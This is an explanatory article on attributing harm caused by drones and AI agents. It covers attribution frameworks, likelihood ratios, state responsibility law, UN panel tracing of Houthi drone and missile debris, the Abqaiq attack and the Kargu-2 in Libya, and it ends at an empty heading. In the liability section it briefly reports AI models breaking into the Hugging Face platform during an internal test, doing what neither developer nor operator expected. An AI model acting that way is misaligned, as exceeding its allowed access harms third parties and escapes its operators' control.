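# Forensic attribution of autonomous systems and AI agents after harmful incidents

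## What has to be shown to attribute a harmful act

Forensic attribution links a harmful act to the person, organisation or state behind it, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators have long done this for bombings, shootings and computer break-ins. The work changes when the damage comes from a drone or an AI agent (a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act on other systems). The people responsible may be in another country, may have made their decisions weeks earlier, and may never have picked the particular target.

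The victim of a harmful act can see its effects, such as a hole in a roof, wreckage in a field or strange logins on a server, but other people hold most of the records that would identify who was responsible. A factory keeps the production ledger, a military unit keeps the launch order, and a model provider (a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it) keeps the log of which account sent which instructions. Many record holders do not answer requests. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) lists 87 official letters sent and 55 replies still outstanding. The panel, a small team that monitors sanctions for the Security Council, also had no access to territory controlled by the Houthis, the armed movement at the centre of its inquiry. The UN had not appointed the panel's arms expert in time, so the report left out a detailed analysis of weapons.

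### Four questions

"Who did it?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four.

- What system did it: which type of drone, or which AI model?
- Who made that system?
- Who operated it, in the sense of setting it running and controlling its goals?
- Who gave the order?

A state may build a drone, a militia may launch it, and a commander who never touched it may have chosen the target. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may rent it out, and a customer may use the agent on a client's behalf. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it without a provider, so there may be no outside log of what it did.

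Evidence of who made a weapon can be mistaken for evidence of who ordered its use. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2018) identified missile remnants and military drones of Iranian origin that had entered the country after the arms embargo began. On that basis it found Iran in breach of the embargo, because Iran "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" the supply. It attributed the missile launches to Houthi forces and their allies. The evidence of origin supported a finding about supply, but the panel did not find that Iran ordered the launches.

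### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of attribution. The Tripartite Attribution Framework divides attribution into levels in a similar way, though it was meant for state cyber operations.

Technical attribution means showing that a system under a particular state's effective control carried out the operation. The evidence is forensic traces such as reused code, infrastructure and timing, and several independent ones have to support the same conclusion because none is enough alone. Operational attribution means using a documented record of the authorisation to identify the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution means showing that the commander who authorised it knew, or ought to have known, what kind of thing the system would do, and did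 not take reasonable steps against its unlawful use.

Malik and colleagues tested the levels on three well-known cases: Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a self-spreading attack that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into US infrastructure. They graded the public evidence like this:

| Case | Technical | Operational | Command |
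|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

A finding at one level does not establish a finding at another, because each level requires different evidence, held by different parties. Traces on the victim's machines can tie an attack to a state's toolkit, but they do not show who signed the authorisation or what that person knew. A leaked order would show that a commander approved an operation, but not that the operation caused the damage in question.

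The Q-Model, an older scheme for attributing cyberattacks, also has three layers (technical, operational and strategic), but it separates them less sharply. In the version that *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) turns into software rules, the investigator works up through the layers, using the conclusions from each as inputs to the next. The two schemes are compatible as long as investigators don't treat a conclusion in one layer as proof of a conclusion in the next.

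The framework has two weaknesses for the cases that follow. It does not treat the maker separately, which matters a great deal when the maker and the user are different parties, as when a militia flies an imported drone. Its operational test is also very strict. US prosecutors charged six named officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya, but the case still counts as operationally undocumented because no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. If such a record exists, the accused state holds it. Under this test, an outside investigator will rarely get past the technical level without a leak, a defector or a confession.

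### Class evidence, individual evidence and custody

Forensic examiners distinguish class evidence, which is shared by every unit of a design, from individual evidence, which is specific to one unit. Wing shape, engine type and a model's characteristic behavior are class evidence, and they narrow the field to everyone who could have had that design. Individual evidence, such as a serial number or the account that paid for a particular run of an AI agent, can lead to one factory batch or one customer if whoever holds the records discloses them.

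*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) describes an invented case in which a drone drops an object on a person and its owner makes this look like an accident. Investigators might have the drone itself, or they might know only its type and buy another. The second drone may not behave like the first, because the owner could have retrained the first drone's image recognition on pictures of the victim and restored the original software afterwards. Even an honest attempt to rebuild the same model would produce a slightly different one, since training starts from random values and the hardware does not always repeat a calculation exactly.

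Class evidence loses value as more people share the class. Analysts who trace hacking groups have relied heavily on which tools a group prefers and the order in which it uses them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers who hand the work to AI agents will converge on the same techniques. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the same concern, but notes that political motive, the trail of money or stolen data, and the ownership of the servers that control an attack can still help with attribution because they lie outside the work that AI takes over. The servers help only while somebody is still using them to direct the agents.

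Individual evidence proves nothing unless it really came from the scene, so investigators need a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. In 2025 the Yemen panel physically inspected equipment that the Government of Yemen had seized, so one side in the war had custody before any neutral expert did. This isn't evidence of tampering, but the panel has to rely on the government's account of where each item came from. The panel's 2018 report describes a precaution for evidence the panel already held, which was to store sensitive material in UN archives when disclosing it would have endangered a source. Digital records raise the same custody problem, because an investigator receives a copy of a provider's session log (the record of one run of model calls) and the provider decides what to copy.

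A sound chain of custody does not protect against a false flag, which is evidence that someone has planted or imitated so that the wrong party takes the blame. An examiner can correctly seal and label fake evidence without knowing it is fake. AI may make imitation easier, for instance by writing attack code in the style of a known group.

Forged documents can sometimes be identified by comparing them with genuine ones, but showing that a document is forged does not discredit the other evidence in a case. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) examined a leaked document about 1,200 fighters from Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, arriving at a Libyan base. Compared with a genuine document, the leaked one had the wrong paper colour, a black eagle instead of a yellow one in the insignia, more than nine watermarks instead of one, and a heading from a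 department that does not exist. The panel discounted the reports that relied on it, though some of the evidence of forgery came from the Rapid Support Forces' own spokesperson, who was not a neutral source. The panel had separately established that about 700 of the group's fighters did deploy to the same area in 2019.

### The likelihood ratio

Investigators can put a number on how far a piece of evidence should move them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is responsible than if someone else is. The investigator starts with the odds as they stood before the evidence and multiplies:

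new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the suspect is responsible ÷ probability of the evidence if someone else is)

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone hits a warehouse, and investigators want to know whether a certain factory built it. Before anyone examines the debris, they put the odds that the factory did at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

The debris matches the factory's design. Every drone from the factory would match, and so would half of the drones that other makers might have supplied, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. This raises the odds that the drone came from the factory from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

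A technician then finds a serial number that falls inside the factory's production run. Investigators would recover such a number from 90% of the factory's drones after a crash, but from only 1% of other drones, so the find is 90 times as likely if the drone came from the factory. This raises the odds that it did from 1:2 to 45:1, a probability of about 98%.

The two ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among drones from other makers, a matching design does not make a matching serial number more likely. Suppose instead that the only other makers whose serial numbers fall in the run are workshops that copy the entire drone, including the number plate. Both matches then occur together in one in a hundred of the other makers' drones, rather than the one in two hundred expected under independence. The ratio for the pair is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 instead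 of 180. The design match adds nothing to the serial number match, and the odds are 22.5 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

A false flag weakens the attribution more. Suppose some workshops want the factory blamed, so one in ten of the look-alike drones carries a number from the run. Half of the other makers' drones are look-alikes, so one in twenty of all their drones shows both features. The ratio for the pair drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%, although the debris is the same as before.

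The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99 and accepted both original ratios would end at about 65%. Motive and political tension affect the starting odds, and two honest analysts can differ over them. All these figures concern who made the drone, so even at 98% the investigators have learned almost nothing about who launched it.

Credible likelihood ratios are hard to obtain in practice. Schneider and Breitinger rightly ask how likely an AI suspect was to make the observed decisions compared with other models, but answering that requires reference data on the other models. For cyber operations, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) lists a labelled collection of past operations with verified culprits among the things its scoring scheme would still need. Without such data, a likelihood ratio is a useful, disciplined way to record a judgement,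 but it should not be treated as a measurement.

### How sure, and of what

The bodies that rule on these cases use different standards of proof. UN sanctions panels describe theirs as the "highest achievable standard of proof". The 2018 Yemen report also refers to findings on a "balance of verifiable evidence". The panels look for corroboration from independent sources, offer those they accuse a chance to reply, and use social media only when other sources back it up. Their standard depends on what is achievable, so a panel that cannot visit a launch site may meet it with less evidence than a panel that can.

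A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty. Judges do not express this standard as a percentage. The 98% in the invented example would not be enough to convict anyone, because it concerns a factory.

To establish state responsibility, a lawyer also has to show a particular relationship between the state and the people who acted, however certain the facts are. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) separates technical, political and legal attribution, and only legal attribution counts towards a state's responsibility. A government that publicly blames another has made a political attribution.

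The main rules for attributing an act to a state are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including its armed forces (Article 4), even when they exceed their orders (Article 7). Malik and colleagues conclude that when a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system, the state is equally responsible whether a human or a machine carried out the final step.

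Under Article 8, the conduct of militias and private hackers counts as the state's if the state instructed them to carry it out, or directed or controlled them while they did so. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, any of which is enough. The degree of control required is disputed. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, but refused to treat everything the rebels did as American conduct, because general dependence and support were not enough. In *Tadić*, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", which requires more than money and equipment and includes a role in planning and supervising operations. The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was deciding a different question,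 and left the degree of control to be judged case by case. Under either test, tracing a militia's drone to a state's factory by its serial number is not enough to attribute the militia's conduct to that state.

Governments often attribute attacks based on secret intelligence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* calls for a rule against claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. Such a rule would guard against invented accusations but would also exclude some true ones.

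### Naming the operator does not settle liability

Even if investigators identify the operator, a court may find no crime. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, describes three situations. Someone who tells an agent to break into a system has the required intent, and the agent is the tool. Intent is less clear when someone gives a capable agent a vague goal, and much depends on how foreseeable the break-in was and whether the person deliberately avoided finding out. The hardest case is an agent that does what neither its developer nor its operator expected, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Evidence that someone ignored warnings or disabled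 safety controls could help a prosecutor in such a case. When Alston & Bird published the advisory on 30 July 2026, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an AI agent.

Civil law is stricter. Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else shares the fault. The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and it doesn't affect federal criminal law.

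The California rule also does not specify which firm loses the excuse when several companies' agents cause harm together. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site in June 2026, describes a chain in which one firm's agent hands a task to a second firm's, which calls on a third's, and the combination causes the harm. A plaintiff would need a record of what passed between the agents at each handover, and most such systems keep none. Even a complete log would not identify the responsible developer unless each agent in it had a traceable identity.

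## Drone and missile debris in Yemen and Saudi Arabia

Drones and missiles usually have traceable identities, unlike most AI agents. Factories print serial numbers on airframes, shippers label parts with batch codes, and engine makers sometimes keep sales records. Investigators have used such marks for a decade to work out where the Houthis get their weapons. The Houthis took over Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and a Saudi-led coalition went to war with them in March 2015.

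### How a panel of experts works

In April 2015 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2216, which obliges every state to prevent the supply of arms to listed people in Yemen and anyone acting for them. The embargo covers Houthi forces because they act at the direction of people on the list. A Council committee oversees the sanctions, and the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, whose 2018 report was signed by five people, investigates for it. The Council told the panel to gather and analyse information on how states were applying the embargo, and to help the committee decide whom else to list. The panel cannot search buildings or compel witnesses. According to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, it reports to the Council twice a year, once confidentially and once publicly.

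The panel's investigation of a weapon starts with the wreckage, which is usually held by whoever was attacked. In November 2017 the panel flew to Riyadh to examine and photograph the remains of four missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, and it returned in December to examine a fifth. It compares shapes, dimensions and markings with those of known weapons. If a part has a maker's name, the panel asks the manufacturer or its government who bought the item with that serial number and when. It then writes to that buyer, and to each later buyer in turn, until somebody has no record or does not reply. In 2017 the panel sent 192 letters. When it reported, a quarter of its requests to states and six of its ten letters to companies were still unanswered.

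The panel sometimes declines to make a finding even when it has some evidence. The United Arab Emirates, a member of the coalition, had captured a remote-controlled explosive boat and shared information about it with the United States and a private arms-tracing company. The panel saw photographs and analysis by others, but the Emirates did not give it proper access to documents and sites. The panel published no analysis of the boat and found the Emirates in breach of their duty to cooperate.

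### Serial numbers on the Qasef-1

On 26 February 2017 the Houthis displayed four drones that they claimed to have designed and built themselves. One was the Qasef-1, a small attack drone with an estimated range of 200 km. Emirati forces already had several. One had crash-landed near Aden airport on 16 November 2016, and eleven days later troops stopped a truck in Marib governorate carrying six more, partly assembled. Investigators from a private organisation that documents captured weapons took the drones apart in the Emirates, and published their results in Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017). Four of the airframes had these numbers:

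| Recovered from | Serial number | Batch code |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, Marib | 22-122-33 | B2 |
| Truck, Marib | 22-122-34 | B1 |
| Truck, Marib | 22-122-38 | B4 |
| Crash, Aden | 22-122-39 | A5 |

The serial number of the drone that crashed in Aden comes immediately after that of a drone found in the truck. Inside the drones, handwritten numbers on the components matched the numbers printed on the fuselage and wings, as they would if workers had built each drone from a numbered set of parts. This is good evidence that one production line made all the drones, but it does not show where that line was, since a Houthi factory could have numbered its drones in the same way.

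Other features support attribution to Iran. The design is nearly identical to the Ababil-II family made by the Iranian state company HESA, and drones in that family have the same "22-" prefix. But someone copying the drone could reproduce both, and Conflict Armament Research took the Iranian prefix from a public web page, which is weaker evidence than examining an Iranian drone directly.

The drones appear to have come in two consignments, because the Aden drone and an engine from a separate attack had "A" batch codes, while everything on the truck had "B" codes. That fits import better than local manufacture. Confidential government sources said the truck had come overland from Oman, a known smuggling route, but the investigators could not check this themselves.

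A state sent the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen a letter with a separate list of serial numbers from the truck. That list mostly matches the one above, but it includes one number (22-1721-39) that Conflict Armament Research did not record, and it also lists components in the truck for up to 24 more drones. A copying error or a loose part might explain the extra number. Resolving the discrepancy would require re-examining the drones, which the Emirates have.

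The panel's strongest evidence came from tracing components of the Qasef-1, at least two of which had gone to Iran after 14 April 2015, when the embargo began. Parts that reached Yemen before that date would not have broken the embargo. Payment for one component had passed through a broker and an account in a third country, which the panel took as a sign that somebody wanted to hide the destination. It concluded that the material needed to assemble the drones came from Iran.

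Other attempts to trace components failed. Conflict Armament Research asked the Chinese maker of the Qasef-1's engine about a serial number. The company replied within two weeks that it kept contact details for its dealers but not for final buyers, sold engines through ordinary online shops, and did not record serial numbers. It also suspected that the engine was counterfeit, because its genuine engines have no air intake tubes.

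None of this identified the person or agency that sent the drones. The panel's finding against Iran depended partly on the fact that Iran had not explained how the drones or their parts left its custody. The panel had written to Iran about the drones on 19 December 2017, and the report went to the committee on 9 January 2018, so Iran had three weeks to reply. Iran rejected the conclusions in a letter to the Council, according to Security Council Report's *S/2018/145* (2018).

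### How the thing was built

The way a drone is put together can separate two makers who use the same design and the same parts. In July 2018 investigators examined a Qasef-1 that Emirati forces had reportedly captured on Yemen's west coast that April. Most of its internal components were the same as before, but the frame combined factory parts with crudely moulded fibreglass. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen*, published in February 2020, compares the two versions:

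| Feature | Earlier Qasef-1 | Hybrid Qasef-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Industrial, precisely made | Part industrial, part crude fibreglass |
| Body markings | Plates with serialised lot numbers | Handwritten numbers |
| Steering motors | Well-made linkages | Same model, rudimentary linkages |
| Circuit boards | Signs of factory quality control | Crudely assembled |

The investigators suspected that the Houthis had built the hybrid frame themselves. The frame is the largest part of a drone and the hardest to smuggle, so it makes sense to produce it locally and import the rest. Attributing the hybrid therefore means identifying one source for the frame, another for the design and possibly dozens for the components.

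A newer drone, the Sammad, had a German engine whose markings someone had ground off. The manufacturer told Conflict Armament Research that it had too little information to trace the engine. The UN panel recovered the engine's number and traced it to a batch of 21 that the manufacturer had exported in June 2015 to a company in Athens. That company resupplied the engines to a firm in Iran, in violation of German law. The grinding suggests that someone in the supply chain expected the engine to be traced. This account does not cover how the engine got from the firm in Iran to the drone in Yemen.

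In 2017 the Houthis fired missiles at Riyadh and other targets more than 900 km away. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen first examined whether these were modified missiles from the pre-war Yemeni army's stock, which had included at least 18 Scud-B missiles and 90 North Korean missiles of the Scud-C type. Lightening a Scud-C had increased its range by nearly 12% in 2016, to about 670 km, but the panel calculated that neither further weight savings nor more engine power could increase it to 1,000 km.

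The fuel and oxidiser tanks in the wreckage were in the reverse of the usual order, an arrangement the panel knew only from the obsolete Scud-A and Iran's Qiam-1 missile. The missile also had no tail fins, like the Qiam-1 and unlike the Scud-C, and three housings from its steering system bore marks very similar to the logo of an Iranian company, Shahid Bagheri Industries. The panel concluded that the maker of the Qiam-1 had almost certainly produced this missile as a lighter version. Uneven welding suggested that it had arrived in sections for assembly in Yemen. However, the panel had no evidence of who supplied the missile or of any intermediary.

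### The gyroscopes

A vertical gyroscope senses which way is up, so the autopilot can keep an aircraft level. All seven Qasef-1 drones examined in 2017 contained the same type of unbranded gyroscope, labelled "Model V10". Investigators later found this type, or an earlier version called V9, in several other places.

| Model | Found in | Place |
|---|---|---|
| V10, numbers 1233 to 2218 | Seven Qasef-1 drones | Yemen |
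| V10, number 2301 | Ababil-3, an Iranian-made drone | Baiji, Iraq |
| V9 | Iranian drone reportedly recovered in 2016 | Afghanistan |
| V9 | Delta-wing drones from attacks in 2019 | Saudi Arabia |
| V10 | Surface-to-air missile on a boat seized in 2019 | Sea off Yemen |

The serial number on the gyroscope from Iraq is 83 above the highest one from Yemen, while the Yemeni numbers span 985. An interviewee in Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body for rebels* reasoned that the two sets came from a single purchase order, "which presumably came from Iran". The Iranian origin remains a presumption because the gyroscopes have no manufacturer's name on them, according to PBS's *Devices found in missiles, Yemen drones link Iran to attacks*, so investigators have nobody to send a tracing request to. The chain of custody for the Iraqi gyroscope is also weak, because Islamic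 State fighters displayed it and Conflict Armament Research read its number from a photograph on Twitter.

The gyroscopes come close to proving where the drones originated if their unknown maker sells only to Iran's drone industry, but they show little more than a shared supplier if it sells to anyone. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the same gyroscope turns up in drones with no connection to Iran. Finds in four countries and on a boat make coincidence less plausible, and several of the weapons had already been linked to Iran on other grounds. However, gyroscopes are small and easy to ship, so they could have been sent to drone builders elsewhere.

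### Abqaiq and Khurais

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and temporarily cut the country's oil production in half. The Houthis quickly claimed the attack. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied any involvement (RNZ, 2020).

The Houthis said they had used ten drones, but the damage did not match their claim. UN officials who visited the sites counted more impact points than ten drones would leave and found more than one type of weapon. This agreed with the Saudi account of at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. A group can get such details wrong and still be responsible, since spokesmen exaggerate or may not have been told. The claim would have been strong evidence if it had included accurate details that only the attackers knew, but it did not.

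The UN panel's argument against the claim was about distance. It has four steps.

1. Use the wreckage to identify the weapons: delta-wing drones, and a cruise missile known as the Quds-1.
2. Estimate how far those weapons can fly.
3. Measure the distance from the targets to the nearest territory the Houthis controlled.
4. Compare the two.

The published summary of the panel's findings, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*, states that the estimated range "does not allow for a launch from Houthi-controlled territory". The distance is not in doubt, since Houthi missiles aimed at Riyadh in late 2017 flew more than 900 km and Abqaiq is farther from Yemen than Riyadh is.

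This argument depends on identifying the weapons correctly, because the Houthis had a drone, the Sammad, that might have reached Abqaiq. Conflict Armament Research puts its maximum range at 1,500 km. The wreckage, however, came from other weapons.

Step two is the weakest, because nobody outside the maker's organisation had test results for the drones or missiles. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, compared the drone with a very similar Chinese model, the ASN-301, which has a range of 280 km. This gives only a rough estimate, since a different engine or a larger fuel tank could change the range considerably. Distance estimates can differ even when radar has tracked the flight. For one missile fired at Riyadh in November 2017, data from a Patriot air defence battery gave a distance of 1,043 km, while an early-warning system placed the launch point farther north and gave 937 km. If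 the drone's real range is anywhere near 280 km, an error of about 100 km would not make the Houthi claim plausible. The cruise missile's range is a separate estimate.

The direction of approach supports the range argument. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, quotes the panel's confidential report as finding that the weapons reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east. An attack from Yemen would be expected to come from the south. Direction alone does not rule out Yemen, because a drone or cruise missile can follow a programmed route past its target and turn back. But that route would be longer than the straight one, and the weapons' estimated range was already too short for the straight route. The United States, an accuser in the case, also said that one of the drones had crossed a point about 200 km north-west of Abqaiq shortly before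 the strike, which agrees with the panel's account.

The weapons' range is not enough on its own to support the panel's conclusion about responsibility. It can rule out launch sites that were too far away, but a Houthi team or an ally could in principle have launched the weapons from somewhere closer. This is unlikely because they would have had to get at least 25 drones and missiles to a site outside Houthi territory without being stopped, but that argument does not depend on range.

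The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen softened its finding on whether the Houthis launched the Abqaiq attacks. In the confidential version of its report, as journalists described it in early January 2020, the panel wrote that Houthi forces "did not launch" the attacks. In the public version, dated 27 January, it wrote that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible", which fits the evidence better. The panel withdrew the public version in April and reissued it as S/2020/326, after learning that one of its letters had never reached the state it was addressed to. The finding on Abqaiq stayed the same.

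The panel called Houthi responsibility for the attack unlikely and did not blame Iran. The US government went further in a statement of 13 February, reproduced as Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020). It presented the report as confirmation that the Houthis "could not have launched" the attack and as support for the conclusion that Iran was responsible. Doubt about Houthi responsibility does not prove that Iran was responsible.

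### What the parts showed

The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, also examined these weapons, but its purpose was to determine whether they had come from Iran. It was reporting on resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restricted Iranian arms transfers.

In December 2019, the UN's head of political affairs, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that the Secretariat was "unable to independently corroborate" that the drones and missiles were Iranian (*Security Council Briefing on the eighth report of the Secretary General*). One difficulty was that some components of the cruise missile had not come from the manufacturers whose names they carried and might have been copies. She described the finding as preliminary.

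Six months later the Secretariat had changed its assessment. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) concluded that the drones and cruise missiles, "and/or parts thereof", were of Iranian origin.

- The maker of two fuel pressure sensors from the cruise missiles confirmed that it had exported them to its distributor in Iran in March 2018.
- Investigators established that an ignition coil from one of the drones had gone to Iran in 2016. This coil came from an attack on a Saudi oil facility at Afif in May 2019, so it bears on Abqaiq only through the similarity of the drones.
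- The missile's jet engine resembled one that Iran had put on display in August 2016.
- In November 2019 the US Navy seized a boat off Yemen with the front section of a cruise missile on board. It matched rear sections from the wreckage in Saudi Arabia in structure and material, and both had identical reference numbers and project labels. The seized missile's navigation equipment also had stickers in Farsi.

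The sensors are the strongest evidence because a company with no stake in the dispute supplied the record, but that record does not show what the distributor did with them. The matching missile sections are strong evidence of a common producer, but the United States held one set and Saudi Arabia the other, and both governments had already accused Iran. The phrase "and/or parts thereof" leaves open whether Iran built the complete weapons or only components.

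Iran said the pressure sensor was not the sort of item a government monitors. That may well be true, and it would weaken an inference from the sensor to the state. A second US seizure, in February 2020, included 15 weapon sights. The exporting country confirmed that their serial numbers matched sights delivered to Iran between 2016 and 2018. Iran's defence ministry had bought ten of them. Iran replied that it had checked similar sights from an earlier seizure in Aden and found that the ones it had imported were still in use with its own units. These accounts are hard to reconcile. An outside inspection of the sights held by Iran's units would help to settle the matter, but the United Nations does not report one.

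The weapons' Iranian origin is also weaker evidence of who launched them than it seems. The boat was seized off the coast of Yemen, which suggests that the missile was on its way to the Houthis. The cruise missile used at Abqaiq was the same type that had hit Abha airport, in south-western Saudi Arabia, in June and August 2019. Although DiCarlo had said that the Houthis were not known to have the delta-wing drone, the panel's public report a few weeks later listed a new delta-wing drone among the weapons the Houthis had used that year. If both the Houthis and Iran had these weapons, finding them at Abqaiq does little to show which of the two attacked. The evidence against the Houthi claim still rests on the weapons' range and the direction of the attack.

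Nobody has publicly established where the weapons were launched. An approach from the north is consistent with a launch from Iran, but Iraq and Kuwait also lie to the north, and a weapon can change course on the way. Radar or satellite records held by states might narrow down the launch site. Neither UN body identified who ordered the attack, and Iranian manufacture alone would not establish this.

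### Local assembly and recent seizures

Tracing a finished drone to a foreign factory has become less useful as more of the work moves to Yemen. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in 2020 that commercial parts such as engines and electronics passed through intermediaries to Houthi areas, where workshops built them into drones and explosive boats. It also found that the Houthis kept receiving complete weapons, including anti-tank missiles and more advanced cruise missiles, some of them similar to Iranian models. The panel's 2021 report still held that the drones were manufactured in Yemen from foreign commercial parts. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on later work by Conflict Armament Research, describes continuing Houthi assembly of advanced weapons. When a drone is assembled this way, an engine's serial number leads to a shop or broker, who may be several steps removed from whoever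 built the drone.

Seizures of weapons in transit avoid some of this difficulty, because the cargo is intact and the crew can be questioned. When the Australian navy stopped a boat carrying ammunition in June 2019, one crew member said Iranian military personnel had delivered the cargo. Between 2015 and 2024, American, British, French and Saudi forces intercepted at least 20 shipments of Iranian weapons bound for Yemen, according to the consultancy MAX Security's *NRF seizes extensive Iranian arms shipment to Houthis in Red Sea*. In July 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni group that fights the Houthis, captured another large shipment in the Red Sea. The captors were again a party to the war, and the UN panel's report that year lacked a detailed weapons analysis.

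## The Kargu-2 in Libya and the question of autonomy

In 2021 a UN report on the civil war in Libya raised the question of whether any person had chosen the target of an attack, which had not come up in Yemen. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. Nobody disputed that STM, a company owned by the Turkish state, had made it.

In April 2019, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the capital and seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey signed a military agreement with that government in November 2019 and then sent advisers, air defences and drones. The government went on the offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

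### What the panel wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the retreat in paragraph 63 of its report of 8 March 2021 (S/2021/229). It wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 as an example and also mentioned other loitering munitions, which wait in the air over an area before diving on a target. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

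The panel's wording is ambiguous. The "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones, piloted from the ground, carried out any given attack. "Remotely" could mean from a distance or by remote control. A munition that does not require a data link may still have had one, with an operator watching through the camera. The panel gave no date, place or target for any Kargu-2 attack, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

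The "significant casualties" in the following paragraph of the panel's report are Pantsir S-1 air defence systems, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. Their crews may have died too, but the panel did not write that. Some readers took the phrase to mean Haftar's soldiers, including James Vincent in a Verge article that Petra Rešlová reprints for students of the law of war in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

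Paragraph 63 belongs to a section on how imported weapons changed the course of the war. One footnote covers the whole section and lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the statement about programming. The panel was stricter about evidence for individual strikes. For example, it did not name the type or origin of the munitions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, because the resolution of its images of the area was too low.

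### What the panel established

The panel's firm finding was that the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya broke the arms embargo and that Turkey was responsible. According to a note to the panel's table of transfers, it does not accuse a weapon's country of manufacture unless it lists that country as responsible. For example, the table includes an Iranian-made anti-aircraft missile that the panel thought Turkey had very probably supplied. The Kargu-2 was both made in Turkey and supplied by it.

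The table gives 27 May 2020 as the date the panel identified the transfer. The drones may have arrived earlier, but March 2020, which many news stories gave as the date of the attack, is only the month the offensive began.

Turkey answered three of the 11 letters the panel sent it between February 2020 and February 2021, and the panel found it in repeated breach of its duty to cooperate. The panel did not list STM among the companies it wrote to, although it may have asked about the drone in a letter to the Turkish government.

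The operator's identity is less certain than the supplier's. The panel placed the Kargu-2 on the Tripoli government's side but did not name the unit that flew it. Turkish advisers were in Libya and Turkish personnel ran some of the intelligence equipment, so the operators could have been Libyan or Turkish.

### The "first autonomous kill"

The passage reached the general press in late May 2021, after Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst at George Mason University, and the journalist David Hambling wrote about it. Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone.

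Several outlets used "may" or "possibly" in their headlines, including Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* (2021). The headline of an NPR story carried by WRVO, *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), stated that such a drone "Was Used In Combat, U.N. Says", though the reporter noted, as did Al-Monitor (2021), that the panel had not explicitly written that it killed anyone.

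Some of the certainty came from shortened quotations of the panel. Axios quoted its phrase as "hunted down and ... engaged", which omits "remotely". Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* used an ellipsis to cut the armed drones and the word "or", leaving autonomous weapons as the only attackers. On that basis, it presented their use in Libya as something the UN had revealed.

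### Denials and doubts

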